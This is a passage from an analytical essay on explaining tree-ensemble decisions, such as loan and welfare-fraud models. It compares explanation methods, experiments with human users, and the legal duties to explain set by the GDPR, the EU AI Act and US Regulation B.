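On Iris, the case had a single sufficient reason. On ionosphere, a dataset of radar signals, a forest of only 16 trees gave 761 sufficient reasons for an average case, all of them correct. If a program returns only the first reason it finds, the choice is arbitrary, and a reader may think that the features it leaves out played no part.

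The last column, the average number of features that had to change to alter the class, varies much less and is below two on every dataset. Contrastive explanations can therefore be short even when there are many sufficient reasons. A low number may also be a warning about the model, because one wrong entry on a form can then be enough to change the outcome.

The search is much simpler without the guarantee. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (Allana, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) builds an explanation from the paths of selected trees. The method keeps the trees whose predictions match the forest's, then discards any tree that does worse overall than another on accuracy, path length and how well its path fits a set of test cases. It then joins the conditions on the remaining paths, keeping the loosest limit when several trees limit the same feature in the same direction.

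They call the result faithful by design because every condition comes from the model, but the loan forest shows that this doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The forest refers an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 60, and only Tree 2 voted for that, so the method would give Tree 2's path, "income at least 30 and debt at least 40", as the explanation. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 60 also meets both conditions, but the forest refuses that application.

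Allana and colleagues tested the method on census, credit card, reoffending and student data. Their forests used randomly chosen tests, up to ten per path, to protect the privacy of people in the training data. With ten trees and no added privacy noise, the explanations' precision was between 66% and 82%. With 100 or 1,000 trees, it was between 39% and 79%. Precision here should mean the share of cases with the stated class among those that meet the explanation's conditions. The printed formula divides by the whole dataset instead. This cannot be right, because precision would then never exceed the share of cases covered, which was often below 15%.

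Even the better figures are hard to interpret. About three quarters of the people in the census and credit card data belong to the larger class, and the forests' accuracy on both was roughly the same, so an uninformative explanation could score about 75% for that class. The method also got slower and its explanations longer as the forest grew, taking up to 56 seconds per explanation with 1,000 trees.

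### How closely short rule lists follow an ensemble

Rule extraction works on datasets for which exact diagrams become enormous. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) compared several methods on 23 datasets with 90 to 17,898 cases and 4 to 57 features. The ensembles were random forests and boosted trees, with 50 to 250 trees and three to six tests per path. Each result is an average over 15 rounds of training and testing per dataset.

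RCProb is a new version of RuleCOSI+, which goes through the trees one by one, combines their rules in pairs, and drops rules and conditions that contribute little. The result is an ordered list of rules like Deng's.

| Method | Random forests: rules | Conditions in total | Fidelity | Boosted trees: rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCProb | 20.0 | 112 | 91.6% | 14.5 | 91.0% |
| RuleCOSI+ | 35.8 | 149 | 90.9% | 25.7 | 92.0% |
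| Deng's rule lists | 14.9 | 43 | 88.2% | 13.7 | 86.5% |
| Hara and Hayashi's regions | 3.2 | 18 | 76.2% | 3.3 | 72.9% |

The best lists disagree with the ensemble on about one case in twelve. Their twenty rules are harder to read than that number suggests, because they contain 112 conditions and each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. The shortest descriptions, with about three rules, disagree with the ensemble on roughly a quarter of cases. Lal and colleagues had found much better overall agreement for Hara and Hayashi's method on their own data, so these numbers depend a good deal on the datasets and settings.

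Obregon also trained an ordinary decision tree directly on the data. On new cases, the tree and RCProb's rules both scored 0.83 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight, while the random forests scored 0.85. The tree had 28 leaves on average and took a hundredth of a second to train, compared with 13 seconds to extract RCProb's rules from a random forest. Obregon treats fidelity as not applicable to this tree because it was trained without the ensemble. But a tree that predicts well will agree with a forest that predicts well on most cases, even if it learned nothing from the forest. Without the tree's fidelity as a baseline, it is unclear how much of RCProb's 91.6% fidelity comes from explaining the forest and how much from both models being right.

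RCProb mainly improves the probability attached to each rule. RuleCOSI+ takes the training cases that match a rule and uses the share that belong to the rule's class. In the random forest experiments, 73% of its rules therefore had a probability of exactly 100%, often based on a handful of cases. The search makes this worse because it tries many rules and favors those that happen to fit the training data perfectly.

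RCProb instead mixes two estimates. For a rule that covers N training cases, of which N꜀ belong to class c, the first is

(N꜀ + τq) / (N + τ),

where q is the share of class c suggested by the trees' own leaves and τ is 5, or N if that is smaller. The second, a Naive Bayes estimate, combines the evidence from each condition as if the conditions were independent, and gets the weight N / (N + 50). Suppose a rule covers five applicants, all approved, and the leaves suggest 80%. RuleCOSI+ would state 100%. The first estimate is (5 + 4) / 10 = 90%, and the second gets a weight of only 1/11, so RCProb's figure will usually be close to 90%.

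On random forests, this reduced the average log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily, from 1.90 to 0.44, compared with 0.30 for the forests themselves. The number of rules also fell by a median of 39%, with no detectable loss of accuracy or fidelity.

These scores compare the rules with the actual outcomes of the test cases, not with the ensemble's vote. A rule that gives approval a 90% probability may therefore be a good estimate of how often such applicants are approved in the data, even if the forest's trees are split 60 to 40. In the random forest experiments, rules that decided fewer than ten test cases were still overconfident, with the stated probability exceeding the observed share by an average of 19 percentage points for RuleCOSI+ and 13 for RCProb.

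## Experiments with people: which kind helps with which task

A program can measure how closely a rule list matches its forest's predictions and how many conditions the list contains, but only experiments with people can show whether using the list improves their decisions. Most such experiments have tested attributions or rough summaries of a model, and many used models other than tree ensembles.

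### What users ask

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) drew up a bank of questions that users might ask about an AI system and discussed it with 20 designers at IBM. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the bank's nine categories. Three categories concern the training data, the model's performance and the use of its output. The other six concern how the model behaves, and most match one of the three levels of explanation.

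| Category | Example from the loan forest | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| How | What is the overall lending policy? | global explanation |
| Why | Why did the forest refuse Ana? | sufficient reason or attribution |
| Why not | Why didn't it approve her? | contrastive explanation |
| How to be that | What would get her approved? | contrastive explanation |
| How to still be this | How far could Ben's income fall before he lost his approval? | sufficient reason with ranges |
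| What if | What if Ana's debt were 20? | running the forest again |

The question bank includes the class-level question but gives it no category of its own. *Information That Matters* (2024), which used a shortened version of the bank with people affected by algorithmic decisions, lists "What kind of instance gets this prediction?" among the questions about keeping a prediction. There, the question is for one person who wants to keep an outcome, whereas an auditor or a marketing department would ask it about the whole class.

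The designers often ranked "why" questions highest, and these came up for every product, typically after a surprising output. They associated "how" questions with people who check a system's quality or can change the model or its data. In many of the "how" questions, users wanted to know only the top features or whether the model used a particular one, which is less than a global explanation. An importance ranking gives the top features but can't establish whether the model uses a particular feature.

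Only three user questions asked what would happen if something changed. Ana would probably ask that first, but most of the products helped professionals make decisions, so their users were not the people being judged. The designers also all worked for one company and spoke on behalf of users.

One person may need several levels of explanation in turn. For *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) asked nine doctors and research nurses what they would want to know about a neural network that predicts events such as unplanned hospital admissions. One participant first wanted to know why a patient was at risk, then what she could change in the patient's care. When the interviewers asked what else would make her comfortable with the system, she wanted to know which algorithm it used and who the training data covered, which would help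 her decide when to rely on her own experience instead.

### Spotting unfair treatment

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, compared global and per-prediction explanations directly. They recruited 160 online workers to judge predictions about whether offenders would reoffend. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature, and it used the COMPAS data. Some participants judged a model trained on the raw data, and others judged one trained on data that the researchers had altered to reduce racial bias. Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation:

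- the weight of every feature, as rows of plus and minus signs (global)
- for each feature value, the share of people in the training data who had the predicted outcome (global)
- single changes to the defendant's features that would reverse the prediction (per-prediction)
- the share of people with the same features who had the predicted outcome, or the most similar person if there was no match (per-prediction)

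Participants rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. For two of the six, the researchers chose defendants near the model's decision boundary, where a change of race could reverse the prediction. Participants rated these two predictions as less fair than the others, and the gap was wider with per-prediction explanations. The difference between showing single changes and showing weights was significant (p = 0.02), and two other comparisons in the same direction were just short of significance (p = 0.07).

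The list of single changes has an advantage here, because race appears in it exactly when changing race would change the prediction. In one explanation, a defendant called Nolan would have received the other prediction if he had been Caucasian. A reader who sees only the weights has to work out how close Nolan is to the borderline. About a third of participants regarded race as a fair or neutral factor, and the explicit statement did not lower their ratings.

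The experiment also made these cases much easier to find. Dodge and colleagues found 23 of them in the raw data, against 992 cases without the problem, but put two in every set of six. Someone who checked six cases at random would have only about a 13% chance of seeing one. Per-prediction explanations expose unfair treatment only in the cases that somebody looks at. An auditor looking for those cases needs something that covers every input, such as an exact diagram searched by a program.

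Global styles, by contrast, were associated with even higher fairness ratings among participants who already trusted machine learning. This is a reason not to count higher ratings as a success. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested visualizations of per-prediction explanations on non-experts, using biased classifiers of tabular data, and found an inverse relationship between comprehension and trust. Judging the explanations by trust alone would therefore have favoured the ones that people understood least, even though losing trust in a biased model is the right response.

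### Does adding a global explanation help?

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports mixed results from giving people a global explanation in addition to per-prediction ones. Some studies found that it improved understanding or kept people from trusting the model too much, while others found that it increased their workload without improving their performance.

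The survey suggests that the task accounts for the difference. Global explanations helped with predictions such as the risk of reoffending, where users cannot easily see from numerical data how a feature affects the outcome. They did not help when users could read a text and check the answer themselves. Loan applications are closer to the first kind of task, so this gives some support to showing a lender's staff the general policy as well as the reasons for single decisions. However, the experiments the survey compares differed in more than the task.

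*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of global feature importance with counterfactual explanations and similar examples, in tasks about reoffending and forest cover. Which explanations worked depended largely on how much participants knew about the subject.

Two newer studies found little difference between global and local explanations, but neither measured whether one leads to better decisions. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants saw both kinds as images and placed more trust in the model that was objectively more certain. They based their choices on the global and local images about equally often. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added AI-written text to existing plots in seven scenarios, five of them with tabular data. Participants' ratings of their own understanding rose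 by 0.36 points for local plots and 0.32 for global ones, and the gains in trust were nearly identical. These figures measure the benefit of the added text, not of the plots, and the ratings may not reflect how much participants actually understood.

### Importance plots and planted errors

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted problems in census data about income to see what data scientists would notice. They watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model trained on the data. Five participants used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The other six used plots of a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. Both groups had a ranking of features for the whole model, plots of single features and explanations of single predictions.

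To create one of the problems, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age. The models therefore predicted unusually high incomes for 38-year-olds. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One of the others was unsure why it happened but said that "the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

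The plots were accurate, since the models did treat an age of 38 as a sign of a high income. An exact diagram would have shown the same quirk. The reader has to find the pattern odd and then suspect the data, but many participants instead looked for an explanation that made sense of it.

Participants were better at recognising the limits of per-prediction explanations. The researchers asked them to suggest improvements to the model from explanations of 20 misclassified cases, and eight of the 11 recognised that they could not do so effectively.

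Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This group was less confident in the model, but found the explanations just as reasonable as the other group did and was no less willing to deploy the model. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model as more ready than not. Respondents who used the additive model's plots answered factual questions about them more accurately than those who used SHAP's. This suggests that a plot's design matters as well as its level, although the two tools explained different models.

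### Anaesthetists and low blood oxygen

*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of a boosted-tree model called Prescience with five practising anaesthetists. The model estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low, and the display breaks this estimate down by feature. In one example, the odds were 2.4 times normal. A high body mass index multiplied them by 1.9, a low tidal volume (the air exhaled per breath) by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and all other factors by 1.2.

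The anaesthetists estimated risks from recordings of real operations. They had Prescience's help on about half the tasks, and no one saw the same task both with and without it. The researchers scored the estimates by AUC, the chance that a case with low oxygen gets a higher risk estimate than a case without low oxygen, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Task | Anaesthetists alone | With Prescience | Prescience alone |
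|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery: any episode during the operation (198 tasks) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery: an episode in the next five minutes (523 tasks) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The anaesthetists clearly benefited from using Prescience, but its explanations may not have contributed. Prescience alone did better than the anaesthetists did with its help, so they could have improved this much just by moving their estimates towards its predictions. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, point out that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions, because nobody saw a prediction without its explanation.

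The breakdown might still be useful for treatment. An anaesthetist can adjust a patient's tidal volume but not their body mass index, so knowing which one raises the risk could affect what the anaesthetist does next. The experiment measured only risk estimates, so it could not test this. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, report that hospitals have largely not adopted such models yet and that there is no standard framework for evaluating them.

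### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts included a group of cases in which the analysts saw the prediction without an explanation. The analysts reviewed card payments for an online retailer whose random forest gives each transaction a risk score. The system automatically approves transactions with low scores and declines those with high scores, and people review the uncertain cases in between.

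In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first showed the analysts only the transaction, then added the score, and finally added one of three kinds of attribution. These came from TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter (another method for trees) and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for similar cases. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

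Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with more transactions (500 per condition instead of 200 or 300) and two kinds of fake explanation. One kind listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Analysts could also escalate a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they would at work.

| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: seconds |
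|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Transaction and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Both, with TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Both, with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Both, with LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Both, with random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Both, with irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

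Accuracy is a poor measure of how well analysts review transactions for fraud. In the 2022 experiment, 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue, so an analyst who approved everything would have been 85% accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also estimated the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They counted the loss as three times the transaction's value for an approved fraud and 0.8 times its value for a declined legitimate purchase. By this measure, no explanation improved significantly on showing the score alone, and the real explanations did no better than the fake ones.

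TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter also made the analysts significantly slower. The 2022 times include a penalty of 600 seconds for each escalated case, which accounts for about 6 of the 16 seconds that TreeSHAP added. Analysts presumably spent the rest reading. Similarly, about 22 of the 28 seconds that analysts saved when they saw the score came from escalating fewer cases.

Amarasinghe and colleagues say the 2021 study found that explanations gave a significant gain in accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues state that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Attributions therefore did not clearly help in either experiment. The main difference was the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022. This may be because half of the transactions in the 2021 study were fraudulent, and analysts used to seeing far less fraud would tend to approve too many of them.

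This evidence counts against showing analysts a list of six features, but not against every per-prediction explanation. Neither study tested sufficient reasons, contrastive explanations or a global account of the forest. Each condition in the 2022 study contained only about 75 frauds, and with three analysts, the results may partly reflect their habits. In interviews, the analysts said the attributions had pointed them to relevant parts of the data. They suggested rearranging the screen around those parts so they would not also have to scan the whole transaction.

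### Descriptions of a class

No experiment seems to have given people an exact class-level explanation and measured what they could do with it. The closest is the second global style used by Dodge and colleagues, which was the same for everyone with the same predicted class. But it gave percentages from the training data for one feature at a time, so it did not show participants which combinations of features the model assigned to the class. *TalkToModel* (2022), a conversational system for questions about a model, answers "What kind of instance is predicted outcome Q?" with a summary of the cases that received that prediction. Such a summary describes typical members of the class and may also fit some cases outside it.

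There is a little evidence that people want this kind of explanation. In *An Interactive Visual Tool to Enhance Understanding of Random Forest Predictions*, Gurung, Lindgren and Boström (2020) tested a forest viewer with five experts at the truck maker Scania. The forest used data from about 6,000 trucks to predict whether a truck's brake pads would last another three months. For a single truck, the viewer showed the features and thresholds used most along that truck's paths through the forest, a small tree that imitated the forest for similar trucks, and changes that would reverse the prediction.

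The experts thought the viewer would help them understand predictions, and many preferred the plots that showed how stable a prediction was. One also wanted to examine several faulty trucks together, in case their problems had the same root cause. A class formula would show which conditions lead the forest to classify a truck as needing new pads. It would not necessarily show why the pads wear out, which an engineer needs to know. The study consisted of interviews after a session of about two hours. It had no control group and did not test whether the experts had understood the forest correctly.

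A class formula would be easy to test with two groups of loan officers. One group could read "debt at least 40 and income under 50", and the other could read explanations of ten single refusals. Both would then pick out the refused applicants from a new set and say whether employment could ever affect a refusal. The group with the formula should do much better for the loan forest, but perhaps not for a forest whose formula fills several pages.

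### What short tasks and ratings miss

In many laboratory studies, participants see an explanation and then predict the model's output. Amarasinghe and colleagues object that people rarely have to do this at work, and cite an experiment in which success at this task did not indicate how well explanations helped with a real decision. The objection is strong for doctors or fraud analysts, who need to know about the patient or the payment, but weaker for auditors, who must establish what the model will do. Asking people to predict outputs also directly tests a global explanation.

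Ratings of trust or confidence don't show whether explanations improve decisions. With the score alone, the fraud analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions. With real explanations they were sure of 27% to 36%, depending on the method, but their decisions were no better and they escalated about as many cases. They rated the fake explanations much lower for quality of information, so they could tell good explanations from bad ones, but this made no difference to their results.

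A single session also can't show how people will use explanations after months of practice. Participants in the fairness experiment spent an average of 18 minutes on it. Gurung and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews captured only immediate reactions, and they recommend studying repeated use over a longer period. Practice may not lead people to rely on explanations more. The fraud analysts saw TreeSHAP first and the fake explanations last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had by then become better at ignoring explanations altogether.

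## Deployed systems and the law: which explanation was needed

People with questions about a deployed tree ensemble often have no access to it. A welfare claimant or a refused borrower gets only the information that the owner chooses or is legally required to disclose, and that may not answer their question.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the technical account of a journalistic investigation, the last version added up the outputs of 500 boosted trees with up to nine tests each. It used 315 features, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city ranked everyone by score and investigated about 1,000 people a year from the top of the list, some of whom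 lost their benefits over small errors.

Lighthouse Reports recounts in *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) that Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share its code. The city handed over the model itself only when it faced possible court action. Feathers (2023) writes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

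The city first supplied a ranking of the features, in which age had nearly three times the impact of the next feature. The ranking did not show whether being younger or older raised a person's score. Once the reporters had the model, they could give everyone in the data the same age, rescore them, and repeat this for other ages. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.559 as the assigned age fell.

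They tested sex in the same way, making everyone a man in one copy of the data and a woman in another. They counted people as flagged if their scores were in the top tenth, the same rule as in the city's own code. The model flagged 1.25 times as many people in the all-female copy, roughly 11.3% against 9.0%. So at least one in five of the people flagged in that copy would not have been flagged as men. For the others, possibly four in five, changing their sex would have made no difference, so a contrastive explanation that listed single changes would not include sex. A flagged woman could therefore read a correct explanation of her own case and not learn that the model treated women worse.

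With the whole model, the reporters could also separate the effect of a feature from the make-up of the flagged group. Parents were over-represented in that group by a factor of almost 1.7, but changing the data to make everyone a parent of one child gave a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from features that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

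Some of the model's worst faults would not appear in an explanation at any level, even an exact diagram of its 500 trees. The training data contained 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model's high risk scores for young people were based on very little evidence. The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud.

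The reporters' tests fell short of a global explanation. They varied every feature separately, but could try only a few combinations. In one, they gave everyone the characteristics of a migrant mother, and the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone those of a single Dutch man. Some of the profiles they created may be impossible, such as a parent well over 60 with a young child. They also lacked records of who had committed fraud, so they could not tell whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men. An exact formula for the flagged class would cover all the combinations, but for 500 trees and 315 features it would probably be too big to read, if anyone could build it at all.

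Claimants, by contrast, needed per-prediction explanations. Imane, a mother of two whom the model ranked as high-risk, was investigated repeatedly although she had done nothing wrong. According to a WIRED story on the website of the Rainforest Journalism Fund, outside auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. An explanation of her score would have given Imane something to contest. It would have needed to include the cut-off, because whether the score calculated from her data put her near the top of the list depended on other people's scores.

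Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021 after the city's own assessments found bias that it could not remove. The model's code contained a script to check whether it flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used the script.

### Insurance investigators and single alerts

At the Dutch insurer Achmea, the company's own fraud team needed explanations. *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) describes a model that scored sick-leave insurance policies with 100 random forests of 500 trees each. The forests were trained on about 40,000 policies, only 129 labelled as fraudulent. The team received a score for each policy, without reasons, and had to investigate by hand.

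Collaris and colleagues built two dashboards for the team. One ranked a policy's features by their contribution to its score and plotted how the score would change as each feature changed. The other showed a few rules that held near the policy. To find these rules, a program generated artificial policies close to the real one and labelled them with the model. It then took the real policy's path through every tree, cut conditions that made little difference to the artificial policies, and kept the most relevant of the remaining rules.

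The five fraud experts who saw the results liked them and preferred the rules. An approximate reason can be useful to such readers, since they only need to know where to start looking and will check the facts themselves. Collaris and colleagues promise a dramatic increase in speed in their abstract, but they report only the experts' reactions, with no measurements of time or accuracy.

They were also worried to find that neither the fraud team nor the company's data scientists questioned any of the three explanation methods, even when provoked, although the methods picked out different features as important, and that the experts mistakenly took the reasons behind the model's predictions to be causes of fraud. Missing data made this confusion worse. Where the duration of an illness was unknown, the data could contain a placeholder such as 9999, so a rule about sickness lasting "less than 50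 years" selected the policies with a recorded duration.

A global summary would not have helped the team much. The model detected fraud in several different ways, which disappeared when the researchers averaged over all policies. In a plot that placed similar policies together, the fraudulent ones were scattered evenly among the rest, so no short description is likely to fit them all. But the explanations of single alerts could lead an expert to assume wrongly that the same pattern held for other policies. Someone deciding whether Achmea should use the model at all would have needed more than these explanations.

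### The European right to an explanation

The leading judgment on explanations of credit scores is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice delivered on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good. The Court did not say what type of model was used.

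Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and that its main purpose is to let them contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet the requirement. The Court suggested that the Austrian court that referred the case could accept information on how far different personal data would have changed the result.

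Ana's refusal falls under this rule if no human reviews it. A printout of the three loan trees would describe every step, but a printout of a forest of realistic size would clearly fail the test. A contrastive explanation fits the Court's suggestion well. The lender could tell Ana that the forest would not have refused her if her income had been at least 50 or her debt under 40, but should add that either change alone would only have got her a referral. An attribution fits the suggestion less well because it contains no thresholds.

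The words "actually applied" are a problem for surrogates. If a surrogate disagrees with the forest about an applicant, its reasons describe a procedure the lender did not use. Even when the two agree on the outcome, they may have reached it differently. A wrong explanation can be useless, as it was for CK, who had been refused a contract but held a document suggesting that her credit was excellent.

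The Court also required that people be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The 11-node diagram tests Ana's length of employment and the three loan trees do not, so a literal list of the data used would depend on how the lender stored its model. But her sufficient reason contains income and debt with either form.

### The EU AI Act

The GDPR right may not help an applicant whom the forest refers to a human. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader in this respect because it covers decisions made "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. Under the text in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), people can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

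For Ana, the lender would have to explain that the forest made the decision by itself and that her income and debt determined the outcome. For a referred applicant, the main elements would include the loan officer's own reasons, which an explanation of the forest would not contain. The article does not specify whether a ranking of features is enough. A sufficient reason would be safer than a ranking because it guarantees the forest's output.

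Article 13 concerns information for the organisation using a high-risk system, not for Ana. Providers must design the system so that the organisation can interpret its output, and must supply instructions. According to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations, the instructions should contain what the organisation needs to answer requests under Article 86. If the lender had bought its forest, the vendor could comply by providing general documentation of the model and a tool that explains single cases. An exact global explanation would help, but Article 13 does not require one.

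Neither article helps applicants much yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include creditworthiness assessments, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. The postponement did not cover Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), so it is doubtful that Ana could rely on it today.

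Under the amended text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act's rules apply to high-risk systems already in service before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that starts using its forest in 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and it isn't clear whether new trees grown by the same program would count as a significant design change.

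### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. They cannot just tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. But the official commentary on the regulation does not require them to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so Ana's notice could lawfully list "income" and "debt" without giving either threshold.

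The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this duty to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, a lender could not excuse itself by saying its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including this circular and, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows, a later one on sample refusal notices. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the bureau did not dispute the content of any of them and planned to review whether to reinstate some. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, so a lender using a forest of 10,000 trees still has to give reasons.

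The baseline problem arises again when a lender chooses which reasons to give. Under the commentary, a lender may compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average among all applicants, or among those who only just passed. As with an attribution, the choice of comparison group can change the result. When Carl was the baseline for Ana's refusal, income scored 0, so a lender that reported only factors with positive scores would leave it out.

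Ana's sufficient reason includes both factors, but for larger models a sufficient reason can be too long for a notice. The sufficient reasons that Chagas and colleagues found in spam data had about 13 features each, and according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. A lender with such a model would have to list only some of the features, and those might no longer guarantee the refusal.

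### Does any rule call for a class-level explanation?

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | Level that would satisfy it | What the lender would provide in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | the person affected | per-prediction, with a short account of the procedure | no refusal with an income of at least 50 or a debt under 40 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | the organisation using the system | global, or general documentation with a tool for single cases | nothing to Ana; the lender itself receives the information |
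| AI Act, Article 86 | the person affected | per-prediction | the forest decided alone, because of her income and debt |
| Regulation B | the applicant | per-prediction | income and debt |

None of these rules mentions a description of a class. The closest is another GDPR duty, which the CJEU reads together with the right in Article 15. A company that makes fully automated decisions must provide meaningful information about the logic when it collects people's data, before there is any decision to explain. At that point the lender could only describe its general policy, and the refusal formula, "debt is at least 40 and income is under 50", would do this in one line. The Vienna court that referred CK's case also asked whether she was entitled to a list of the profile categories showing what each meant for a person's rating, but the CJEU did not make such a list a minimum requirement.

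Equality law can make a class-level explanation necessary, but it gives no one a right to obtain one. Dutch law prohibits indirect discrimination, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people as high-risk because of their language to be indirect discrimination by origin. To apply this to a model, someone has to establish whom it flags. After nearly two years of requests, Lighthouse Reports found that the Rotterdam model flagged people about 2.2 times as often when the data recorded poor Dutch instead of good Dutch. A data protection authority would not have to depend on a city's cooperation, because the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its work.

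### What disclosure costs

According to Lighthouse Reports, public authorities have typically refused to disclose their fraud models, arguing that this would lead to more fraud or reveal proprietary technology. How easily people can game a model depends on its features. People can't make themselves older to avoid suspicion, but the Rotterdam model also counted how often they had emailed the city, which they could easily change. The same holds for loans. The lender has no reason to object if Ana pays off some debt to get below 40, but it would object if she hid the debt in a relative's name.

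A lender that explains only single decisions may still reveal its policy. The most general correct reason for Ana's refusal is also the formula for the whole class. With a more complex model, applicants would have to pool many explanations to learn as much, though each contrastive explanation that includes a threshold would reveal another part of the decision boundary.

Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets when it declined to tell CK more. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests case by case. A country cannot have a law like Austria's, which excluded access as a rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Different readers can therefore receive different levels of explanation. An authority could examine the lender's entire forest and check whether Ana's short explanation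 is true, without the forest becoming public.

The same procedure applies to other people's data. The expert in CK's case thought CK could verify the explanation she was given only with a list of other customers' scores, calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. Giving her that list could compromise those customers' privacy, so a court may have to check the explanation for her.

A city can also release private data by accident. Rotterdam refused to give the reporters its training data and sent them charts of each feature instead, but the file behind the charts contained the real records, without names or postcodes. The city later admitted that "this should not have happened".

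Explanations can leak information about the training data. Allana and colleagues describe attacks that use explanations to infer whether a particular person was in that data. Such a leak would have been sensitive in Rotterdam, where the training data consisted of people the city had investigated for fraud. A surrogate decision tree can leak more than the model it imitates, especially if it fits the training data too closely.

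One defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the trained model. In tests by Allana and colleagues, the attacks did no better than guessing under strong privacy settings. With enough trees, the explanations also stayed similar to those from unprotected forests. However, many of the unprotected explanations were imprecise, so this similarity does not make the private ones reliable enough to justify a refusal.
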